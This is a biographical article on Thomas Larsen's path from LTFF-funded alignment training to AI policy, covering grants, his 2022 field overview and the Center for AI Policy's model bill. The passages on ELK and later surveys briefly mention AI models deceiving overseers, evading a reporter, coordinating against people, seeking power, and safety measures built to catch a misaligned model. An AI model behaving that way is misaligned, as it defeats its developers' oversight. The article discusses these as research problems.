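# Thomas Larsen, the Long-Term Future Fund and His Move from Alignment Research to AI Policy

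## What the Long-Term Future Fund's records show

Thomas Larsen is a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, and the founder of the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety regulation. Before both roles, he did technical alignment research, which he began in 2022 in a training programme that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) supported.

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, especially when the systems are more capable than people. Newcomers who wanted to work on it at the start of 2022 had few places to go, according to Caleb Parikh, director of Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds), the LTFF's parent organisation. He recalls that many of the openings were informal mentorships, some of which began with a cold email or a conversation at a conference. His recollection appears in *April 2023* (Bergal,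 Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the LTFF's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, which lists the fund's grants for that period and gives written reasons for some of them.

The LTFF collected donations and spent them on work against catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026) reports that the fund made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. In its busy period, the sixteen months from January 2022, it made 327 grants, roughly two-fifths of all its grants. These came to $12.16 million, or about $37,000 each on average.

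Many of these grants went to individuals, and some paid them only to learn. The fund gave Amrita Nair $1,000 in July 2022 for three months of study, to test whether technical AI safety suited her. Brian Porter received $60,000 that September to spend a year moving from academic philosophy to alignment research. The fund justified such upskilling grants by saying it existed partly to get "qualified and thoughtful individuals" working on catastrophic risks, so it counted a better-informed person or a change of career as a result in itself. Parikh added that many applicants could have gone to big technology companies or finance, and that some could have earned more than $400,000 a year doing similar research at an AI lab. He expected low offers to push some of them there.

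Charity law complicated this kind of giving. In late 2021 the fund recommended Peter Hartree's $60,000 grant for independent study and other projects to a private donor instead of paying it from its own money, because the public benefit of "independent study" is sometimes hard to prove (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *December 2021*). In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh (2026) wrote that legally complex grants, including those to individuals, had taken up disproportionate time, and gave this as one of his reasons for stepping back from the fund.

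### From application to payment

Under the rules in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime*, applicants could apply to the fund at any time of year and request $1,000 to $500,000, or more in some cases. In 2022 the LTFF received an average of 69 applications a month, about twice as many as in late 2021. It turned some away without a full assessment and accepted half of the rest over the sixteen months. The median applicant waited 29 days for an answer.

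One fund manager took charge of each application and decided, mostly by judgement, whether the project deserved money at all. An evaluator who answered questions under *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023) guessed that managers did an explicit back-of-the-envelope calculation for 5 to 20% of grants. In the payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues describe one disagreement between managers that went to a vote. The fund tended to lean towards paying when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because it thought strong individual enthusiasm was a better sign of a rare big success than mild general approval.

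The manager then reviewed and adjusted the applicant's budget. For personal stipends, especially for new and unproven people, managers often started from about 70% of what the applicant would earn for similar industry work where they planned to live. Managers granted requests close to that figure and considered adjusting those far from it, based on factors such as the applicant's track record. Parikh conceded that managers were readier to cut a high request than to raise a low one. Parikh and the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, then reviewed the amount.

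A hypothetical applicant might earn $150,000 a year at a company. At 70 per cent of that salary, or $105,000 a year, a six-month stipend would be $52,500. The fund would probably grant a request for $50,000 in full but reduce one for $80,000.

The 30% discount was meant to save money and to deter people who saw a grant as easier than a job, with less supervision and less pressure to show results. Oliver Habryka, another manager, used the same rule but also thought that self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more, since they pay for their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Adding his supplement to the hypothetical stipend gives $126,000 to $147,000 a year, which cancels much of the discount on paper. Parikh's account of the procedure includes no such supplement. Two managers could evidently arrive at quite different sums for the same person, and Parikh wrote that managers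 sometimes disagreed about how much to pay.

The fund showed each payout report to its grantees before publication, and they could decline to appear in it. The lists therefore include some grantees by name and others as "Anonymous", with a sum, a month and a short purpose. Some grantees do not appear at all.

### The search for a grant to Larsen

None of the three payout reports covering the second half of 2021 to March 2024 mentions a grant to Larsen, but the reports are incomplete because some grantees chose not to be included.

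| Period of the payout report | Named grant to Larsen | Grantees who asked for no public report |
|---|---|---|
| August to December 2021 | None | 2 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | None | 52, with $1.41 million |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | None | 13, with $529,819 |

The two later reports list Larsen at the top as an author. By 2023 he was assessing other people's applications as a guest fund manager, a temporary evaluator who works alongside the permanent ones, and LTFF documents from these years name him in that role.

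The middle row matters most because it covers the year in which Larsen trained and, with Eli Lifland, wrote a widely read overview of the alignment field. About one in six grantees in that period asked for no public report. Such a request is not strong evidence of anything, since Linchuan Zhang, a permanent manager, suspected that some people wanted anonymity only because a public funding source can be annoying. There is no reason to treat any of the anonymous entries as Larsen's.

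The fund also published these grants in EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which covers 1,591 recommended grants from all of the organisation's funds between 2017 and 2025. The payout reports are fuller because they include the managers' reasons. They give no amount for a personal grant to Larsen, and there may never have been one.

### The grant to SERI MATS

The reports do document funding for the programme that trained him. In June 2022 the LTFF granted $316,000 for an eight-week programme by SERI MATS, now called MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. Bergal made the original assessment, and Parikh wrote up the reasons the following year. Parikh named seven mentors who took part in a shared office in Berkeley: John Wentworth, Evan Hubinger, Stuart Armstrong, Beth Barnes, Mark Xu, Leo Gao and Alex Gray.

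Larsen was one of Wentworth's scholars in the summer of 2022, according to *Thomas Larsen*, a short biography on MATS's website. MATS describes that summer's cohort as its first full-scale one, with 31 scholars and seven mentors, and says it spent five weeks online and then eight weeks in Berkeley. The number of mentors, the length, the place, the date and Wentworth's name all fit Parikh's account. It is therefore fairly safe to infer that the $316,000 paid for Larsen's cohort, although Parikh did not say which cohort the money was for. The write-up contains no budget from which to work out how much of the money reached any single scholar.

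Parikh supported the grant because the programme had many more qualified applicants than places, and he believed it had substantially increased the number of mentored positions in the field. The vast majority of its fellows also reported a good experience. This is evidence of demand and satisfaction, but he offered no measure of the research the programme produced. He saw a weakness in what happened after the programme. Trainees at an established organisation can often move into a job there, while MATS fellows had fewer natural routes to a position with a manager. Many fellows went back to the LTFF for a stipend to work alone.

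Larsen found a position at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, where he continued his work, according to MATS's biography. He also took part in a second cohort in winter 2023 under Nate Soares. He estimated that MATS had taught him alignment more than three times as fast as his alternative, which was to study infra-Bayesianism on his own because he liked mathematics and had no view yet on which parts of alignment mattered. (Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent can learn and act when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly.) The figure deserves little weight, since it is his guess about his own progress and comes from a testimonial on the programme's site. His description of the alternative is more useful. The LTFF was also paying for that kind of study, and in July 2022 it gave Viktoria Malyasova $4,400 to learn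 infra-Bayesianism before she joined SERI MATS.

The fund had also been supporting Larsen's mentor, Wentworth, for some time. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists $35,000 for Wentworth to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that very different minds tend to settle on the same high-level concepts. Later that year the LTFF found him another $50,000 from a private donor, and in September 2022 it gave him $180,000 for a year's research. It also paid $45,000 for Aysajan Eziz to be his apprentice. Habryka, who assessed that application in 2021, admitted that he knew little about Eziz and approved it because he wanted more people working with Wentworth. The fund was evidently willing to pay for a place with the right mentor for its own sake, and SERI MATS offered many such places.

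### What the fund paid for similar work

Several people did get grants in their own names for work like Larsen's in 2022, when he was surveying the alignment field, judging its research agendas and continuing his research after SERI MATS.

| Grantee | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Ryan | April 2022 | $25,000 | Evaluating agendas in alignment theory |
| Gergely Szucs | June 2022 | $70,000 | Six months to write an overview of alignment research and begin contributing |
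| Chris Patrick | June 2022 | $5,000 | A guide to AI safety researchers and their recent work, for lay readers |
| Jeremy Gillen | October 2022 | $40,000 | Six months to continue research begun during SERI MATS |
| Sam Marks | January 2023 | $26,000 | Three weeks for three people to review alignment agendas |

Szucs's grant works out at $140,000 a year and Gillen's at $80,000, compared with $105,000 in the hypothetical case above. A rule that starts from each person's industry pay and then adjusts towards what they requested will produce differences like this even among people doing much the same job. The table is therefore a guide to what the fund pays, but it cannot be used to estimate anything Larsen received.

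Szucs's grant shows that the LTFF thought an overview of the field was worth paying for. The grant came in the same month as the one to SERI MATS, and his project was similar to the overview that Larsen and Lifland later wrote.

Money was also easier to get then than it would be a few months later. Managers rated each application numerically and funded those above a threshold, the funding bar. At the end of 2022 the fund raised the bar because less money was available for projects of this kind. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruist causes, had collapsed in November. Bergal calculated that 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022 would have fallen below the new bar. Her figure is accurate only if managers' ratings meant the same thing before and after the change, which is hard to be sure of because the group of evaluators was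 changing. She did not say which grants made up the 28%, so it is unclear whether they include the SERI MATS grant or any of the first four in the table.

The funding shortage then worsened. In early July 2023 the LTFF had $992,870 in reserve, about one month's spending at its recent rate, and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the higher funding bar. The bar rose several more times and peaked around September 2023. By the time Zhang and colleagues published their report in 2024, it had fallen to about its early 2023 level, still higher than when Larsen started at SERI MATS.

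## The 2022 overview of alignment research

In May 2022, before he surveyed the field of alignment research, Larsen posted an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory, on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research first appears. Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor had set out the theory in a series of dense posts, and Larsen thought most people who tried to read them gave up. The first post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, now has a note near the top that does not recommend the series to newcomers.

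The theory addresses a weakness in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian agent spreads probability over complete descriptions of the world and rules some of them out as evidence arrives. In Larsen's example, the world consists of two bits. The agent thinks the world might be 00, 01 or 10 and gives no probability to 11, the true state. When it sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain of 10. Larsen argued that real agents always give no probability to the true world, because they are part of it and too small to hold a full description of it.

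An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, so a hypothesis can describe one part of the world and make no prediction about the rest. The agent then chooses the policy π with the highest expected utility U in the worst environment e that its set of environments, E, allows:

π* = argmax over π of (min over e in E of the expected value of U, given π and e)

Larsen applied this rule to Newcomb's problem. A perfect predictor puts $100 in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind a second box, which holds $1. A player who reasons that the contents are already fixed takes both boxes and gets $1. In the infra-Bayesian treatment, impossible cases in which the predictor is wrong count as infinitely good, so they are never the worst case. The worst case is then $100 for taking only the closed box and $1 for taking both, so the agent takes only the closed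 box. Larsen also showed that the method fails if the player can see into both boxes. A policy that earns $100 then ranks equal to one that earns $1, unless the predictor has some small chance of error.

In June he did the same for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, in *Intuitive Explanation of AIXI* (2022). AIXI treats every program that could be producing its observations as a possible world, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of code. After each observation it discards the programs that would have produced something else, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Larsen noted that no computer can calculate these weights exactly, and that AIXI is not part of the world it reasons about, so it has no model of itself and might drop an anvil on itself. Infra-Bayesianism is partly an attempt to fix the second problem. *AIXI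 Agent foundations*, a later series on the theory, recommends his explanation with one reservation about objective randomness.

Larsen then took part in SERI MATS. His opinions at the end of the summer give context for his estimate of how much faster he learned there than he would have alone. He put the chance that this type of theory would connect with deep learning in time at under 10%, but still considered infra-Bayesianism by far the most promising direction if alignment turns out to require a formal understanding of AI systems. In his testimonial for MATS, he credited the programme with giving him a much deeper view of the alignment problem, which let him concentrate on what he thought were its most important parts.

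### How Larsen and Lifland made it

Larsen wrote most of *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Larsen and Lifland, 2022) during the programme. He and Lifland spent about 75 hours on it and posted it on LessWrong in late August. Larsen wrote roughly 85% of the text, and Lifland wrote the rest and helped to edit and structure it. They thanked three people for comments, including Caleb Parikh of EA Funds.

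Earlier overviews included Evan Hubinger's comparison of 11 proposals for building safe AI and a yearly review for donors by a writer called Larks, but Larsen and Lifland thought no good source explained who was doing what in technical alignment, and why. Their final version covers 24 groups or agendas, which works out to about three hours each. These range from OpenAI, with about 30 alignment researchers, to one person's summer project.

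A typical entry describes the problem a group is working on, its approach and the motivation, and gives at least one author's opinion. Some entries lack one of these parts, usually because the authors did not know enough. They described the opinions as independent impressions, many of which they would change easily, and said they were much less certain after considering other people's views. Larsen also reviewed the work of his mentor, Wentworth, whose research on abstraction he called promising. He disclosed the connection in the introduction.

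### Two of the entries

Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) was a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group of three researchers that included Paul Christiano. It starts from a powerful AI, the predictor, which forecasts the state of the world and acts on its forecasts. ARC wanted to train a second model, the reporter, to tell people what the predictor believes. The obvious method, training the reporter on answers that people have labelled as true, also rewards a model of what people *think* is true. That model is easier to learn because a human is simpler than the AI, but it would be useless in the cases that matter most, where the predictor knows something that people have got wrong.

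As Larsen understood it, Christiano wanted a minimal AI that could help with safety research, and this required a way to detect deception. A working reporter could do this during training. Because each training step changes a model only slightly, the reporter might detect a misaligned thought while it was still small. The next step could then correct it, or developers could stop training.

Larsen considered ELK one of the most promising approaches, but he was not sure a solution existed even in theory. He also worried that training against the reporter would push the predictor towards thoughts the reporter would misread. If the reporter had to be smarter than the predictor, it might become dangerous itself, or the two might coordinate against people.

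The second ARC entry describes Beth Barnes's plan to measure how close language models were to being able to successfully seek power. She was building a dataset of simulated situations in which a model tries to gain power, and aimed to develop an automated test of how far a model was from being dangerous. The test would measure only a model's capabilities, not its alignment. AI companies could use the result to decide whether it was safe to build a larger model.

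Lifland was very excited about this, mostly because he wanted to know how much current models understood about their own situation, a subject with plenty of speculation and little data. Larsen thought the test would help only if AI improved gradually enough for people to keep measuring it, and he saw about a 70% chance of a jump too fast for that. Even with gradual progress, someone would still have to persuade the companies to slow down when a test came out badly.

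### Where the authors disagreed

Larsen and Lifland had quite different expectations about AI, especially in their timelines, or estimates of how long it would take to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most work. They gave these estimates in passing, in entries on other subjects.

| Estimate in 2022 | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until AGI | About 10 years | About 25 to 30 years |
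| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI | About 70% | About 45% |
| Chance that deep learning will scale to AGI | About 95% | Over 80% |
| Chance of a future with suffering on a vast scale | Under 1% | About 5% |

Larsen's median estimate for AGI was ten years away, and Lifland gave only a 10 to 15% chance of AGI within that time. This difference affected their assessments. The company Conjecture was studying how to do science on a problem that allows only one attempt, and Larsen had mixed feelings about stepping back from the problem in this way. Lifland was a bit more positive, which he attributed to his longer timelines.

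The most explicit piece of reasoning in the overview is Lifland's estimate for Ought, a non-profit where he used to work. Ought made Elicit, an AI research assistant, and wanted developers to supervise the *process* by which an AI reaches an answer and not only the outcome. Lifland was fairly optimistic about using AI tools to speed up alignment research. He was less hopeful about the supervision of process, because it would need several things to go right in turn:

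- Systems supervised this way are competitive with ordinary end-to-end training for building AGI: 10%.
- If so, they are also substantially more aligned while being as capable: 3%.
- If both hold, Ought builds AGI or strongly influences whoever does: 1%.

Multiplying these gives 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00003, or 0.003%. Lifland noted that this might still be acceptable given the stakes. He valued such a chance at $17 million to $167 million, assuming a 50% risk of catastrophe from AI and using a proposal for pricing small reductions in existential risk.

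The three figures were off-the-cuff guesses, so their product could be far off. If each were three times too low, the correct answer would be 27 times higher, or about 0.08%. One commenter also objected to the last step, because every alignment group needs to influence whoever builds AGI, and even researchers inside DeepMind would have to convince the rest of the company. This objection seems right. The 1% counts against Ought only to the extent that Ought had less influence than its competitors. The first two factors are specific to Ought's approach, and together they come to 0.3%.

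### Corrections and objections

The overview anticipated mistakes and explicitly relied on Cunningham's Law, the joke that the quickest way to get a right answer online is to post a wrong one. This worked well for the entry on DeepMind. Rohin Shah, who worked on alignment there, replied with a long list of projects, some unpublished, and explained that the team had no single agenda. Larsen admitted he had not known about most of the projects and revised the entry. Another DeepMind researcher said the team had 20 to 25 people.

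Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which tries to interest mainstream machine-learning researchers in catastrophic risk, prompted a partial rewrite of the CAIS entry. Adam Gleave, a board member of the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR), pointed out that FAR was missing, so Larsen and Lifland added an entry by copying his description from the comments. The entry is therefore accurate about FAR's intentions, but its only independent judgement is a short opinion from Lifland, who found FAR's projects hard to evaluate.

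Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works to prevent futures with extreme suffering, objected that the overview's phrase "foundational game theory research" did not accurately describe CLR's scope. Larsen added a note on CLR's other work, but the summary table at the top still contains the phrase.

David Krueger, who ran an alignment lab at Cambridge, called the lack of academic groups "a pretty glaring oversight". Lifland replied that he knew little about most of them and invited them to send short write-ups. Another commenter thought this was unfair to professors who had already published their work, and suggested starting with Google Scholar. Larsen answered that he had just spent about two hours reading academic papers and websites. He said he could summarise the research fairly quickly but struggled to work out why people were doing it. Someone replied that the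 field should judge work by its technical content and worry less about motives.

The critics made the stronger case. A paper can be useful for alignment whatever its author's motives, though an overview meant to explain "why" does need to cover them. Larsen and Lifland added entries for Krueger and three of the other academics he named, but these are thin in places. Larsen guessed at Krueger's motivation and wrote that he did not understand Sam Bowman's research well enough to comment. Publishing early and asking for corrections produces good information about groups whose members read LessWrong and have time to reply, but Larsen and Lifland still had to read everyone else's work themselves.

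A related complaint was that the overview covered DeepMind's team of more than 20 in slightly less detail than Team Shard, a few people who had been working together for months, or infra-Bayesianism, largely one person's project. The commenter suggested listing each group's size and age, and the final table has a column for them.

Larsen argued against prioritising CLR's focus, the risk of vast suffering, because he put its probability at under 1%, compared with 70% for existential catastrophe. A commenter objected that a future of vast suffering could be several orders of magnitude worse. A 1% risk deserves as much weight as a 70% risk if its outcome is 70 times as bad, so Larsen's probabilities alone cannot settle which to prioritise. The objection does not address his second reason, that CLR's theoretical research did not look very tractable.

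### Later surveys

A LessWrong moderator held off promoting the post while the authors were still revising it, and the site later curated it. Guides for newcomers linked to it within months, and MATS's strategy curriculum linked to it in March 2024. But the authors had never promised to maintain it, and a reader asked for an update almost two years after publication.

*Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), written by other people, came out fifteen months after the overview and links to it. Its entry on Elicit quotes, almost word for word, Larsen and Lifland's two-part summary of Ought's impact. The review calls its predecessors "mostly too old to guide you". It covers far more agendas than the overview, and mostly links to published critiques where the overview gave its authors' opinions. It also includes estimates of staff and funding. Like the overview, it invites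 corrections, warning that it probably contains more than ten inaccurate claims and encouraging readers to point them out.

The series became annual. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third edition, organises about 800 links. Its authors spent only about two hours on each entry, less than the average for the 2022 overview, so the newer survey is more useful for finding out what work exists than for judging its quality.

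Several of the 24 groups had already changed course by the 2023 review. Most of Ought's staff had moved to a new organisation built around Elicit. Conjecture had turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI that reasons in humanlike and therefore more predictable ways. Redwood Research had dropped its work on training models never to produce harmful text and was testing whether a developer's safety measures would catch a deliberately misaligned model. Tamera Lanham's summer project, also in the overview, had grown into a line of research at Anthropic. Her idea was to make a model reason in plain English so that people can check its reasoning for deception. The University of Oxford closed another of the 24 groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, in April 2024.

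### How the judgements have aged

Larsen doubted that Anthropic's attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, part of a field called interpretability, would scale to AGI. He thought that models would get harder to interpret as they grew, and said that a counterexample would change his mind. The field grew anyway, and the 2023 review estimated that about 80 people were working from the bottom up to reconstruct what networks compute.

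By 2025 some researchers had given up on complete reverse-engineering and were applying simple tools to specific safety problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* describes this work. The tools include probes, which read information from a model's internal activity, and steering, which alters that activity to change what the model does. This approach fits Larsen's doubt about a complete account of a large network. It also suggests that his standard was too high, since a tool that detects a hidden goal could be valuable even if nobody understands the rest of the model.

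He also dismissed Anthropic's training of language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and did not see how it would help to align AGI at all. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) offers some evidence against him, since more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' specifications. According to the essay, however, this improvement is too slow for the rising stakes, and resistance to deliberate attack remains unsolved. Its graphs are drawn from intuition. Good behaviour in weaker systems also cannot settle Larsen's objection, which was about systems more capable than people.

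The judgement on Barnes's evaluations is easier to test. Her project grew into METR, an independent organisation best known for its graph of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* treats this graph as the clearest sign of steady exponential progress, which may have recently accelerated as AI speeds up its own development.

So far, progress has been fast but continuous enough to measure, an outcome Larsen thought only about 30% likely. A jump could still come later. Meanwhile, evaluation has become its own field. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* counts 34 papers on testing for particular capabilities or tendencies, 13 on autonomy, and 11 on models' awareness of themselves and their situation, the question that interested Lifland most.

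Larsen's other worry, that companies might not act on the results, looks stronger now. Shah, who had corrected the DeepMind entry in 2022, now leads AGI safety and alignment there. In a December 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that the safety community should stop chasing companies' commitments and tests before release, and put more effort into expert oversight and AI governance.

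## From alignment research to policy and forecasting

The case for leaving technical research first appears in an appendix to Larsen and Lifland's overview, where Larsen set out his general view of AI risk. Many organisations had economic and social reasons to build AGI before anyone knew how to align it, and he thought all of them would have to hold back. He called anything that changed this course a pivotal act, whether one event or many small actions.

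Larsen thought it would probably be very hard to carry out a pivotal act without advanced AI, for example by transforming the world's governments. If it was feasible, though, he wanted alignment researchers to stop their research and help, because their work usually also makes AI more capable. The alternative was to use an aligned AGI, whose developer would face an "alignment tax" of extra research, computing and engineering to make the system safe. Larsen saw about an 80% chance that this would include more than a year of development time, so the developer would probably need more than a year to spare. Slowing AI would therefore help with both approaches.

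His other reason was that he expected the field of AI safety to keep growing exponentially until AGI, so most of the work would happen shortly before it arrived. If the field doubled every year, for instance, one extra year at the end would add as much work as all the previous years combined. He was already applying this view in the overview's entries, where he wanted Anthropic to publish less of its interpretability research because it could speed up AI, even though it also helped safety somewhat.

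Larsen allowed for an exception. Alignment might need a long chain of thought that takes one researcher ten years and that ten researchers cannot finish in one year. A large influx of newcomers at the end would then help less. But a delay would still give that one researcher more time, and a little over two months later Larsen was counting this in favour of delay.

### The argument for buying time

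In November 2022, Larsen, Akash Wasil and Olivia Jimenez turned this view into career advice in a LessWrong post, *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. Buying time meant delaying dangerous AI so that alignment research has longer to succeed. Wasil and Jimenez had recently run a one-day strategy retreat that included a few people from AI labs. The three had nearly always encouraged technical people to work on the core of the alignment problem, but they had changed their minds. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were trying to buy time and recommended raising that to 40 to 60%.

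The argument assumes that AGI is likely within 5 to 15 years and that current approaches to alignment will probably fail. Someone who expects ordinary training to produce well-behaved systems has little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

The piece starts from the premise that delaying AGI by a year gives every alignment researcher another year to work. A commenter called Emrik calculated the break-even point on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Akash Wasil had also posted the piece. In a field of 300 people, an average researcher does 1/300 of the work, so a year spent buying time adds more research than a year of doing research if it delays AGI by more than 1/300 of a year, or about 1.2 days. Larsen and his co-authors roughly estimated that an hour of a researcher's time spent this way would yield 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research, though they were still revising the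 figure.

They also thought some delays were worth more than others. If companies stopped only after finding in a test that a nearly finished system was misaligned, the extra months would come when the field was largest and knew the most. Researchers would also know what kind of system they had to align, and they might have AI assistants, which could plausibly make a year's work 5 to 10 times as valuable as a year's work in 2022. Persuading companies to publish less in 2022 would buy time without the last two advantages.

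The premise about talent is easier to dispute. Larsen and his colleagues found it plausible that the best alignment researchers were more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, and expected people's success at buying time to vary less. On this view, a median researcher does more good by buying time for the best ones. They thought many median SERI MATS scholars could write an empirical paper that makes an abstract risk concrete, but did not expect them to invent a research agenda. They thought people with a reasonable chance of being among the best should stay in research, and that 6 to 12 months of trying would often show who those people were. Yet Larsen, who had himself been in the field for less than a year, and his colleagues conceded that it is extremely hard to tell who among the top 10% of junior researchers will end up at the very top.

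They were especially keen on three ways to buy time. One was more contact between safety researchers and AI companies, through conferences and joint projects. Another was writing papers that demonstrate theoretical risks in real machine-learning systems. The third was Beth Barnes's evaluations of dangerous capabilities. This is surprising because in August Larsen had thought it about 70% likely that AI would advance too abruptly for such evaluations to help.

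All of this was supposed to work through the companies. If their staff took the risk seriously and had concrete steps to take, the companies would scale up more slowly, publish fewer advances and make agreements with each other. The authors treated a greater willingness to accept the alignment tax as a side benefit, but a commenter posting as TW123 thought it should be a main one, because coordination might decide whether companies adopted any alignment proposal.

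### Objections to buying time

Linchuan Zhang of the LTFF, who posts as Linch, guessed that about 30,000 people were advancing AI and 300 were trying to align it. He wrote that, at first glance, this made buying time 100 times less efficient than alignment research. Emrik replied that the number of opponents affects both kinds of work, so it cancels out. Zhang disagreed, arguing that AI companies would gladly adopt a cheap alignment method but would resist a delay.

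The two calculations are more consistent than this exchange suggests. If 30,000 people advance AI by one year each year, stopping 100 average ones for a year delays it by 1.2 days, Emrik's break-even point. Nobody is likely to achieve that one conversation at a time, but a single decision by a company's leaders easily could, so the argument depends on reaching people with that much influence. Emrik later became much less optimistic about buying time but still considered it a high priority to investigate.

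Oliver Habryka, the LTFF manager, thought the world would get a lot worse if more people followed the advice, even though buying time was among the top candidates for his own work. He argued that telling people AGI will be powerful and dangerous mostly makes them want a part in building it. Campaigners are tempted to exaggerate, and he thought young people who spend their first years in the field convincing others cannot engage honestly with the ideas. He also expected vague concern about safety to produce bad rules, and said that heavy regulation of reactor design had not made nuclear power safer.

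One reply pointed out that only some of the proposed projects involved persuading anyone, and the authors had warned of serious risks. This is fair, but a warning does little to control who acts on a post addressed to the whole field. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, doubted that anyone the post convinced to switch would be good at the work. He thought the authors had reinvented AI governance under a new name, apparently without finding out what people in that field already understood.

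Commenter Max Clarke argued that a failed alignment project leaves the world as it was, while clumsy outreach can make machine-learning researchers less willing to cooperate later. Another commenter replied that quite a lot of advances in AI capabilities had come from work originally meant for alignment, citing OpenAI as the main example. It is not obvious which kind of work backfires more often.

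Larsen thought the best argument against buying time was that if OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few similar companies slowed down, a less careful developer might reach AGI first. He and his co-authors guessed that these companies were more than six months ahead, and preferred measures that would slow the whole field. They were also willing to accept some of this risk, because they thought catastrophe would mostly come from not having a solution to alignment.

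Larsen expected a safe AGI to need more than a year of extra development. If the leading companies were only about six months ahead, they could not make enough time for that work by themselves, and something would have to hold back their competitors too.

A commenter called Mau thought the obvious candidate was government, which the post had mostly ignored. Antitrust law might stop companies from agreeing to slow down, and lawmakers could change it. Governments could also act if one company refused to cooperate with the rest. The post had admitted that its authors had little experience of thinking about government. Less than ten months later, Larsen was running an organisation that lobbied Congress.

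### From MIRI to the Center for AI Policy

Larsen continued technical work for a time. *Ways to buy time*, the follow-up post, suggested looking for flaws in the alignment proposals that major labs were likely to use, and said that he had a list of technical projects and wanted collaborators. His second SERI MATS cohort and his research at MIRI also date from this period. According to the Center for AI Policy's profile of him, he also contracted for OpenAI and worked on standards for developing the most advanced AI systems.

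Larsen moved into policy from MIRI, where, according to the 2022 overview, researchers thought technical alignment was extremely hard but had even less hope for policy. His LessWrong comments from this period help to explain why he chose policy anyway.

In one of them, Larsen argued that safety research should aim either to give an AI all of human values and let it act on them, or to build an AI with a limited task that contributes to a pivotal act. He thought almost nobody was working on the first. He asked people working on the second why they did not carry out the act themselves, and they usually answered that it was too difficult for humans. But an AI that can do what humans cannot is also capable enough to be dangerous, and the plan works only while the AI focuses on its task and does not start to reflect on its own goals. He thought this made alignment research particularly difficult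 to hand over to an AI.

In a comment on a report about AI risk, he described two main ways to avoid catastrophe. Companies or countries could agree not to deploy dangerous systems until someone had solved alignment. Or researchers could solve it while others made the world harder to attack, for instance by restricting access to computing power and shutting down dangerous training runs. Both approaches require someone with the authority to block dangerous training or deployment.

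He also wanted refusals to last. A paper on testing models for extreme risks recommended that developers delay or pause a training run if the results were worrying enough. Larsen was disappointed that it did not recommend cancelling the run. He reasoned that if nobody can align a system much smarter than people, the test result will be just as worrying after a few months' wait unless alignment research makes real progress.

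In August 2023 he launched the Center for AI Policy as its chief executive, with Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer, as legislative director and Jakub Kraus as chief operating officer. The group wrote in its launch post that governments would probably need to prevent unsafe AI development for several years, and that this would require them to secure computing resources, understand the risks and be ready to shut projects down. It wanted to build a "stop button for AI" in the US government. It wrote legislative text and promoted it immediately, while many other organisations were developing ideas for later use, and it openly told policymakers that it was motivated by the risk of human extinction.

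### What the Center proposed

The Center published its full model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, in April 2024. The bill based developers' obligations on how dangerous a system was likely to be. *RTFB*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's (2024) detailed reading of the bill, describes four levels of concern.

| Level of concern | What the bill required |
|---|---|
| Low | Nothing |
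| Medium | Monthly checks for gains in capability |
| High | A permit and various safety measures |
| Very high | A permit and further safety measures |

A new federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would enforce the rules. It would judge each permit application against a set of rubrics, so a developer could not qualify just by meeting fixed requirements. The agency could update the bill's technical thresholds, such as its definition of a high-performance AI chip, as algorithms became more efficient.

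The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) lists the other main provisions: monitoring of AI hardware, civil and criminal liability, whistleblower protection, and emergency powers for the agency to deal with imminent threats. A critic wrote that the emergency powers could last six months. Green-Lowe replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them.

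This bill addressed the problem of rivals much better than the 2022 post did, because a permit system applies to careless American companies as well as careful ones, without anyone having to persuade them first. It does not bind developers in other countries, however, and a regulator would still need good enough tests to decide which systems deserve a permit.

Larsen was no longer executive director when the bill came out. A Center for AI Policy job advertisement with a deadline of 30 October 2023 gives him that title, but the April 2024 release gives it to Green-Lowe, so he stepped down between the two. He may then have joined the board, since the web address of his profile contains "bod", a common abbreviation for board of directors, but the profile gives no title or dates. The launch post he had published as chief executive already included the bill's licensing, hardware monitoring, liability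 and emergency powers.

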